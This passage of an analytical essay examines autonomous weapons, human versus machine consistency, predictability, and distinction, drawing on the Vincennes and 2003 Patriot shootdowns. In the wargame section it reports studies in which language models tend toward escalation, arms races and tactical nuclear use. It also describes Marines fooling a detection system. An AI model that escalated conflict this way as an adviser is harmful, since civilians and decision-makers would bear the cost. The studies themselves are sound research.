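The experts did agree about extreme cases. In a reply to the comments, two of the researchers, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, wrote that experts can reliably recognise an attack whose harm to civilians is plainly disproportionate, and that the rule's drafters may have meant to forbid only such attacks. Amichai Cohen, another legal commentator, doubted that the rule was ever about a number. He reads it as a set of duties to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever is best informed, and investigate afterwards. In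 his view, an officer who would stop at 50 deaths and another who would stop at 500 might both have obeyed the law.

Two years later de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *In Bello Proportionality*, argued that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. They proposed looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. A commander's superiors might then ask whether a conscientious and humane officer could have made the same decision. Several different decisions could meet that standard, so the proposal makes some variation between commanders easier to defend. It is of little use to an engineer who needs a threshold, because software has to apply a number or some other test, and the experiment offers no agreed one.

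### Two captains and one airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is unusually good evidence about a decision to fire, because Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his investigators could compare the crew's recollections with the ship's computer records.

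The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. One operator's equipment also picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a plane on the ground, but the operator reported an F-14 and most of the crew accepted the report. One of the ship's guns then jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

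The crew broadcast warnings, but the airliner did not answer. One officer said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited when the aircraft reached that distance. A crew member then began reporting that it was losing height, although according to the tapes it climbed the whole way and was at 13,500 feet when the first missile struck. Rogers fired at a range of about ten miles. He had decided to do so less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat.

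Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the false reports of a descent. They blamed fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit that expectation. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. His chief adviser on air defence could have read the altitude on his own console but trusted what he heard. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had used only the data from the ship's computers, he might not have fired.

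The sensors were right and the frightened people were wrong, which makes this about as good a case for automation as naval history provides, but the correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that the system could not identify types of aircraft. He thought the false altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and would not answer. A machine would also have fired if it treated those three facts as proof of hostility.

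General George Crist, who reviewed the same inquiry two weeks before Crowe, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He censured the adviser for passing it on unchecked. Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Neither reviewer was under fire and both had days to think, yet they disagreed about what mattered and whether anyone deserved blame.

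The naval historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, explains the descent differently. The computers had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched it to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using for it. They gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry's timeline fits part of this account, since it shows a crew member selecting a distant aircraft under 4474 for five seconds. If Cox is right, the combat system contributed to an error that the medical team attributed to stress.

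The Sides was about 18 miles away and received much of the same radar data through an electronic link. Its captain, David Carlson, also believed at first that the contact was an F-14. In an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he says he judged it no threat because it was slow, climbing, emitting no radar signals and well within range of American missiles, and because F-14s had no record of attacking ships. Some of his crew recognised an airliner's code, but he learned of this too late. Cox writes that Carlson thought the contact was an airliner, which conflicts with Carlson's account.

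Carlson's assessment was correct, but he did not challenge the Vincennes because he trusted the more advanced ship's equipment more than his own judgement. He recalled thinking, "He must know something I don't know."

The two captains faced different facts. The aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and would pass the Sides at a distance, which the US Department of Defense inquiry lists among Carlson's reasons for judging it harmless. Unlike Rogers, Carlson was not in a gunfight, and nobody told him that the aircraft was diving. The comparison shows that a reasonable officer could read the correct data as harmless, but not what Carlson would have done in Rogers's position.

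Temperament may also have mattered. Carlson later wrote that other officers in the area knew the Vincennes for its aggressiveness and called it "Robo Cruiser" (Los Angeles Times, *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). According to Cox, Rogers had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. A machine that took over only the final decision to fire would still have had to make it in the crowded, hurried situation that Rogers's earlier choices had created.

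### Arkin's case against human soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020) summarises Arkin's argument that robots often have a better picture of their surroundings than soldiers and are not motivated by self-preservation, fear, anger, revenge or misplaced loyalty.

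Arkin's argument rests mainly on self-preservation. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot can wait because the worst outcome is the loss of the robot. Arkin also cites the Vincennes, arguing that software need not discard information merely because it contradicts what the operator expects. He claims only that robots could break the law less often than people do, not that they would be perfect. He has designed software to block unlawful attacks, which he calls an ethical governor.

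Arkin relies on a US Army survey for evidence of how soldiers behave. The Army's Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006, and about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when there was no need. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about 17 per cent thought they should treat all of them as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to say they had mistreated civilians.

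These answers are alarming, and the true figures may be worse, because some people will not admit to misconduct even in an anonymous survey. But the answers do not show how often soldiers shoot people wrongfully, which is what Arkin needs to know. Most of the questions were about attitudes, and a Marine who won't say that civilians deserve respect may still not shoot them. The figure of one in ten counts both kicking a prisoner and breaking a door for no reason. The respondents were also Americans fighting insurgents who hid among civilians, in one of the worst years of the Iraq war. Soldiers in another army or a different kind of war might answer very differently.

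Anger and mistreatment may be linked because anger caused the mistreatment, or because months of heavy fighting made soldiers both angrier and rougher. In the second case, a robot without anger would still face the conditions that made civilians hard to tell from fighters. The survey also did not measure how often soldiers held back out of pity or shame, which a robot would lack too.

The comparison also lacks figures for robots. Arkin was describing machines that did not yet exist, so he could compare the recorded failings of soldiers only with the intended behaviour of a design. Pfaff accepts that machines may behave better than people in some conditions, but points out that they also make mistakes. Settling the matter would require testing a particular weapon and a particular group of soldiers on the same task.

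### Why two soldiers decide differently

Soldiers' decisions differ for several reasons. Some of the variation is noise, meaning unwanted scatter caused by tiredness, fear, a bad mood or a misheard report. Some comes from reasonable disagreement about values, such as how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a headquarters. Some is only apparent, because the soldiers faced different situations and each responded correctly.

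Rest and better information affect these causes of variation differently. Noise tends to fade when the person has slept and looks at the facts again. For example, the crew member who reported that the airliner was diving would not have defended that report after seeing the tapes. Disagreement about values remains even when people are rested and better informed. Correct responses to different situations can look inconsistent until someone examines each case closely enough to see how the situations differed.

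Noise is the only kind of variation that is clearly worth removing, because nobody benefits when a villager's life depends on whether the sentry had enough sleep. Armies can reduce noise without handing the decision to a machine, for example by resting crews or having a second person check important reports. After the Vincennes shooting, Crowe recommended that designers look at ways for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

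Disagreement about values is harder to judge. Fairness is one argument for reducing it, since two families living beside similar targets should get the same protection whichever colonel is on duty. Governments can give every commander the same limit, but whoever sets it still has to choose between something like 50 and something like 500, and a poor choice then applies everywhere. Disagreement within a staff can also be useful, because an officer who objects may prompt the others to look for a less harmful plan. Kremnitzer suggested narrowing the differences by asking how many of one's own civilians the enemy could justifiably kill for the same advantage. The question may restrain officers who overvalue their own targets, but people will still answer it differently.

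Armies want soldiers to respond to differences between cases. Statman and colleagues credited the experts for allowing more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. A commander who gave the same number for both would have answered more uniformly but followed the law less faithfully. A machine might also respond to such differences, but only if its designers had given it a way to detect and weigh them.

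### Bias and noise

Statisticians have a standard way to separate scatter from consistent error. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, and noise is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter around their own average. If the correct answer is known, then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The equation holds because each person's error is the group's average error plus that person's difference from the average. Squaring and averaging the errors makes the cross terms cancel, because these differences add up to zero.

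Suppose 20 people are inside a building and four officers estimate the number as 10, 14, 22 and 26. Their average is 18, so the bias is −2. The squared distances from 18 are 64, 16, 16 and 64, which average 40. Adding the squared bias, 4, gives a mean squared error of 44. A machine that always answered 18 would have a mean squared error of only 4. One that always answered 10 would be just as consistent, but its mean squared error would be 100, more than twice that of the officers.

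Removing noise from decisions does not remove bias. Pfaff describes software that some American units in Iraq used to choose safe routes for convoys, based on records of attacks. Convoys had stopped using one of the most dangerous roads, so the records showed no recent attacks there, and the software eventually rated it among the safer ones. A convoy followed the recommendation, and American soldiers died in an attack. Running the software again on the same records would have produced the same bad recommendation.

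Fear produces noise if it makes some soldiers shoot early and others freeze, but bias if it makes nearly all of them shoot too early. The robot Arkin proposes, which would wait longer than a frightened soldier, mainly corrects a bias, and it does so because somebody designed it to wait.

The equation can be used only when there is a correct answer to compare judgements with. The airliner's altitude had a correct answer, as does the number of people in a building, but Statman and colleagues found no way to establish one for the acceptable number of civilian deaths. Without one, testers can measure how much judgements vary but not how biased they are. A machine that always gives the same number will therefore do well on the only test they can run, whatever that number is.

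### When every post makes the same mistake

Armies also need to know whether mistakes happen together. If each of 1,000 guard posts has a 2 per cent chance of firing a wrongful shot on a given night, the average is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 wrongful shots a night. If the mistakes are independent, as they might be when sentries are tired for different reasons, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so on most nights the number falls between 11 and 29.

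If every post instead ran the same software, with a single flaw that had a 2 per cent chance of being triggered everywhere at once on any night, the average would still be 20. The standard deviation, however, would be 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), which is 140. On average, all 1,000 posts would fire on one night in 50, and nothing would go wrong on the other 49.

Real forces fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how closely errors go together with a correlation, which is 0 for independent posts and 1 for posts that always fail together. In this example the average stays at 20 throughout, but the standard deviation rises quickly:

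| Correlation between posts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 14.7 |
| 0.1 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 140 |

Soldiers' errors are partly correlated, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. The officers on the Vincennes had all heard a warning about an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Three crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, and Fogarty's investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. Identical machines do not always fail together either, since a flaw that depends on local light or weather will appear only at some posts. But copies of one program share all its faults, while two sentries from the same barracks still differ in eyesight, temperament and how well they slept.

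A shared flaw is also easy to miss. Over a 30-night trial, the human posts would fire about 600 wrongful shots, so the problem would be obvious. The machines would have a 55 per cent chance (0.98 to the thirtieth power) of finishing the trial without a wrongful shot. A commander who compared the two records would probably choose the machines, though both have the same average error rate. The 2 per cent also covers only accidents. An enemy who discovered what triggers the flaw could set it off at every post, whenever they chose.

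Identical machines are easier to fix once somebody finds a fault, because engineers can correct every post with one update, whereas rest helps only the sentry who gets it. An army could also install different programs at different posts, or update a few posts at a time, so that a single fault could not spread to all of them. Two posts might then respond differently to the same approaching person, which would bring back some of the variability that the machines were supposed to remove. That variability may still be worth accepting on a tense border, because governments can investigate and apologise for 20 scattered shootings, but a neighbour that saw 1,000 posts open fire in the same minute would probably take it for an invasion.

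## Are machines predictable?

The case for machines assumes that a machine always responds to the same input in the same way. Many weapons do, but commanders need to foresee what a weapon will do at a particular time and place, and they may be unable to do so even if the weapon is fully deterministic.

### How a deterministic weapon surprises its users

An air-defence gun might follow a single written rule: fire at any object that flies towards the gun at more than 250 metres per second and does not answer a radio challenge. The rule contains no randomness, so engineers who replay the same radar data will get the same shots every time.

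Testers cannot replay data that the gun has not yet received. If the software reads 30 on/off signals, they can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion, and testing one combination a second would take 34 years. Real sensors report speeds and angles on a fine scale, so the number of possible inputs is far larger. Testers therefore try a sample and assume that the gun behaves similarly for the values between those they tested. That assumption fails near a threshold such as 250 metres per second, where readings of 249 and 251 lead to opposite results.

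The surroundings can also change. On a desert test range, anything flying at the gun that fast is a missile. Near an airfield, it may be a friendly jet landing with a dead radio, and the same rule can kill its pilot.

A deterministic machine is only guaranteed to give the same output if its internal state is the same as well as its input. A gun that tracks objects stores what it detected earlier. If one gun briefly lost an aircraft and picked it up again, it may label the aircraft differently from a gun that tracked it throughout. Two crews looking at identical screens could then see their guns act differently.

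Machines are also harder to predict when they react to other machines. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* explains why. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, so a $100 book would reach about $23 million after 52 rounds. Both rules were simple and deterministic, but neither seller could have foreseen the result from one rule alone. Rival navies with automatic weapons would be in a similar position, and each would have good reason to hide its rule from the other.

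Finally, the people who use a weapon seldom know its rules in detail. The manufacturer may keep them secret, or instructors may teach a simplified version. A crew taught that the gun "fires at missiles" will expect it not to fire at aircraft, although the rule does not mention aircraft.

### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes two senses in which a weapon can be predictable. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs a task as well as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission. In the study's example, a drone mapping a network of tunnels may fly faultlessly, but nobody outside can predict which way it will turn because nobody knows where the tunnels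 lead.

A landmine is technically predictable but not operationally predictable. A drone with an erratic motor is technically unpredictable, but it is operationally predictable when its users fly it over an empty stretch of sea, because they can foresee nearly all the harm it might do.

Engineers can improve technical predictability by testing and repairing the machine, but even with more testing, nobody could predict which way the tunnel drone will turn. To improve operational predictability, commanders have to learn more about the place or narrow the task, as the limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09 are meant to do. Improving one kind of predictability can also reduce the other. If engineers build a drone that copes with more situations, commanders will send it into more of them and know less in advance about what it will meet.

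### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on air defence for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies. When Patriot was first fielded in 1984, the US Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. In Hawley's view, the war left the army with unwarranted trust in the mode.

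At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment challenged the object to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

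Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the programmers should have used much tighter criteria based on the threat from Iraq. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

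The board found one clear malfunction, in the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge but had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot's interrogator for encrypted codes was working, but the battery had not loaded the simpler unencrypted codes that coalition aircraft also used. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account. The Tornado crew followed those procedures, and the Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement.

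US Central Command, which ran the war, put more of the blame on the transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful for judging whether the weapon was predictable, because transponders fail and designers of an air-defence system have to expect it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises. A fully working Patriot was therefore liable to classify a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder as a missile if the aircraft descended towards it.

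Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of how this happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

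Hawley says electromagnetic interference had caused the radar to show a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had wanted a second look at any target before firing, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. When the track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but standby was all that prevented an automatic launch, so the first available launcher fired.

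The two versions are partly compatible, since Central Command may have counted the order to bring the launchers to ready as the order to launch. They are harder to reconcile on what the radar detected. Hawley wrote his personal account years later, though he had studied the official inquiries for the army. If he is right about the order, the commanders' precaution had changed the effect of an ordinary command, and the officer who gave the command either did not know this or forgot.

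Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software could misclassify aircraft, but that developers had not fully corrected the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The army's board of inquiry criticised that training for its emphasis on "rote drills". The crews were surprised partly because people who could have predicted the error had not told them about it.

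Rare errors also mattered more because Patriot operated among many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over the same 30 days. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. If every flight carried that risk, testers who watched 1,000 flights would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A commander who knew only the per-flight rate would have greatly underestimated the chance that a Patriot launch would hit a friendly aircraft.

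The board's remedy was to give operators more control over each engagement. That would make a battery's behaviour depend more on who was on duty. It would also be a disadvantage against heavy missile attacks, for which the largely automatic design made sense.

### When nobody has written the rule

After the Tornado was lost, investigators could find the criteria that the aircraft had met. In a learned model such as an image classifier, they would find no such criteria, only millions of internal numbers adjusted during training until the model's labels mostly matched those on the pictures.

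Even if engineers fix those numbers after training, the classifier is harder to predict than the imaginary gun, because its users do not know which features of a picture determine the result. Suppose most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on bare earth and most of the lorries were on roads. The classifier might rely partly on the ground. It would still do well on test pictures from the same collection, where the same pattern holds, but it might label a lorry parked in a ploughed field as a tank.

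Developers can look for such faults by varying the background and checking whether the label changes, but they can only test backgrounds they think of. Testing is harder still if the weapon keeps learning after delivery, because its parameters change after testers have examined them.

### Sampling and rounding in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, add randomness of their own. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often less likely tokens appear:

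probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the software is choosing between only two tokens, "hold" with a score of 2 and "fire" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "hold" 73 per cent of the time and "fire" 27 per cent. At 0.5, the figures are 88 and 12 per cent. At zero, by convention, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

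A temperature of zero should therefore make the model deterministic, but on ordinary servers it often does not, because computers round numbers. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last ones. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

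Horace He and colleagues at the American company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The main cause was the load on the server. The number of requests it processed together affected the order of the arithmetic, so other people's traffic could change a user's answer.

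He's team then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of operations no longer depended on the load, and all 1,000 answers were the same. An army could therefore have a deterministic language model, though it would run somewhat slower. The army would know that the same request always produced the same answer, but it would not know how the model would answer a slightly different request.

### Language models in wargames

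Researchers have tested language models on imaginary military crises. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan, set in 2026. In the first of two moves, the teams recommended rules of engagement, including how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to plan a response. The researchers varied what teams heard about the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's intentions.

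They then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of six people playing the same game, usually by writing out the team's discussion. They ran 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up. For 16 of the game's 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

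The models responded strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others. They became more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers asked for a discussion first or went straight to the decision, a difference that should not affect how a government responds to a crisis. Yet describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. A user who tried to restrain the model by describing cautious advisers would have misunderstood how it worked. The experts had a blind spot too, since telling them whether the weapon was accurate had no detectable effect on their choices.

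Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used almost the same scenario but let the models answer in their own words. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models. For each simulation they collected 20 answers to one request at a temperature of 1, scored the difference between each pair from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones, and averaged the 190 scores. To interpret these scores, they had first tested the scale on altered versions of ordinary texts. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

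Each of the five models gave answers that differed in substance. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Human advisers would also write different memos about the same crisis, so the scores do not show that the models vary more than people. But at that setting, none of the five would suit someone who wants machines because they always respond in the same way.

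Shrivastava and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and reworded the request without changing its meaning. For most of the models, the rewording could alter the answers more than random sampling did. Removing the randomness would therefore have left a large source of unpredictability. Two staff officers who described the same crisis in slightly different words could have received different advice, even though each would have got the same advice if they had asked again.

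A third study from that year, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and colleagues, tested five models, with one model playing all eight nations in each simulation. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the models tended to seek greater conflict and engage in arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

The models in all three studies are now out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, so someone who had tested it only in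 open-ended games would have expected restraint. Games between models cannot show what human leaders would have done, and a model may not act in a real crisis as it does in an obvious game.

These researchers all tested general-purpose models rather than weapons, using them as advisers or as players, so their results are weak evidence about a narrow target classifier.

### Predictability as a test for weapons

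Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist who has campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons, uses predictability to help decide which ones are acceptable. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), he argues that adaptive machines in complicated surroundings will sometimes act in ways nobody foresaw, and that the danger grows with the power of their munitions. On this view, a drone that fires nets at other drones may be tolerable even if it sometimes behaves unpredictably, but a submarine with long-range missiles would have to meet a far stricter standard.

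It is sensible to weigh the chance of a surprise against the damage it could do, but people have to estimate that chance, and testers cannot count failures they have not imagined. The Patriot crews' superiors would probably have called their weapon predictable in February 2003. A weapon that does something unlawful every time can also pass this test, because its behaviour is no surprise.

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus regards unpredictability as the main objection to autonomous weapons at present. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he argues that other well-known objections, such as the claim that killing by machine violates human dignity, do not set these weapons apart from older ones. He worries about accidents. An autonomous tank could run over a civilian on the way to its target, or an autonomous submarine could mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel.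 He argues that deploying such a weapon is reckless in most places where states have recently fought, because the people deploying it know that it may do something they did not foresee. He makes an exception for some settings, such as extremely remote ones.

Leveringhaus uses the same point to answer the common objection that nobody would be responsible when an autonomous weapon does something unexpected. He argues that the people who launched it are responsible because they knowingly took the risk.

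But he treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. He describes autonomous weapons as unpredictable partly because nobody can say which enemy tank they will attack, or when. This operational unpredictability is harmless if every vehicle in the area is an enemy tank. The second kind is failure of recognition, such as mistaking a refugee boat for a warship, which engineers may be able to make rarer. The charge of recklessness is strongest when the two occur together, because a weapon that sometimes misidentifies ships is then operating where its users cannot predict which ships it will meet.

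Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus gives three answers. First, autonomous weapons could not simply take over from soldiers, especially where someone has to tell combatants from civilians, so human error would remain. Second, Leveringhaus judged in 2022 that the machines were unlikely to perform better than people with the technology of the time, though newer tests could overturn this. Third, a fully armed weapon can do far more damage than one soldier. But a bomber pilot can also do far more damage than one soldier on foot, and it would be better to compare the autonomous weapon with the crewed weapon it would replace.

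Another reply is that attention to predictability misses the worst harm. S. Kate Conroy, a researcher on military AI, told a panel at an international Red Cross conference that "focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes." Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that people carefully planned and carried out some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current wars, using limited AI that did exactly what they asked. She adds that what counts as predictable enough will vary with the organisation and its military objectives.

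Conroy is right that no standard of predictability will stop a commander who means to do harm or accepts a great deal of it. A more predictable weapon would serve such a commander better. But she did not compare how many people are killed on purpose with how many are killed by mistake, so it is hard to say how few bad outcomes the standard would prevent. Nobody on the American side wanted to shoot down the Tornado, and narrower classification criteria might have saved its crew.

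Predictability may also help a little with deliberate harms. A commander who deliberately destroyed a village with an unpredictable weapon could blame a software fault. If a weapon does only what its users expect, that excuse is implausible, and an investigator can concentrate on the users' orders.

### What the enemy can predict

Both a weapon's users and their enemy want to know what it will do. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger who watched the singing man, recounts a trial of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days refining it using US Marines who walked around in front of it. Then they challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed himself in branches from a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human sentry would have noticed a box moving across open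 ground, even without being trained to look for one.

The Marines had only a day to find a weakness, but an enemy who captures a drone can experiment on it for months. If the drone is deterministic, a trick that works once will work again under the same conditions, and probably on every other drone running the same software.

Some randomness can make a machine harder to evade. Suppose a drone guards two roads but can watch only one each night, and a smuggler uses one road a night. If the drone follows a fixed timetable and the smuggler learns it, the smuggler gets through every time. If the drone's software picks a road at random with equal chances, the smuggler gets through half the time, even with a full copy of the software. The drone's users cannot predict which road it will watch on a given night, but they know it will watch one of the two and catch about half the attempts.

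The designers of that drone limited the randomness to which of two roads it watches, and it applies the same rule for recognising a smuggler on both. With a language model at its usual settings, chance can affect the result wherever two continuations have similar scores. If officers let such a model control the drone, chance might affect whether it fires.

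## Does predictability let a weapon tell fighters from civilians?

Soldiers need to know how their weapons will behave, and rules of engagement also require them to know something about the person or object they are aiming at. Each level of command may tighten the rules it receives but not loosen them. The full rules for an operation are usually secret, but the basic terms are public, and most Western forces use some version of them.

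### What soldiers must establish before they fire

The first step is positive identification, which US forces in Iraq defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Seeing that a man has a rifle is not enough to meet that standard.

If a government has declared an enemy force hostile, its soldiers may attack members of that force simply for belonging to it, even if they are asleep. Without such a declaration, or when soldiers cannot tell who belongs to the enemy force, they have to go by what a person does. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the unit or the people it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, though under the standing US rules "imminent" need not mean immediate. A soldier who fires because of hostile intent is acting on a prediction of what someone else will do.

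US commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent, whatever other rules are in force, so even an air-defence crew under "weapons hold" may fire in self-defence. The force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. Some allies define self-defence more narrowly, in line with their own criminal law, so two soldiers on a joint patrol may have different permissions to fire at the same man.

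Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at night without slowing. The guards shine a light at it, then fire a flare, then a warning shot, then shoot at the engine, and only then at the driver. These steps give the driver time to stop and the guards some evidence of the driver's intent. Someone who missed the sign will probably brake at the flare, and a bomber probably won't. The method can fail terribly, because a frightened driver may speed up, and American soldiers killed Iraqi families at checkpoints in this way. A machine could follow the same steps with less haste than a guard who expects an explosion, but it would still have to distinguish a panicked driver from an attacker.

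### The treaty rules

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires reviews of new weapons. The United States never joined it but accepts many of its rules as binding customary law.

Under the basic rule of discrimination in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. An attack is also indiscriminate if its expected civilian harm is excessive, which is the proportionality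 rule that experts apply so differently.

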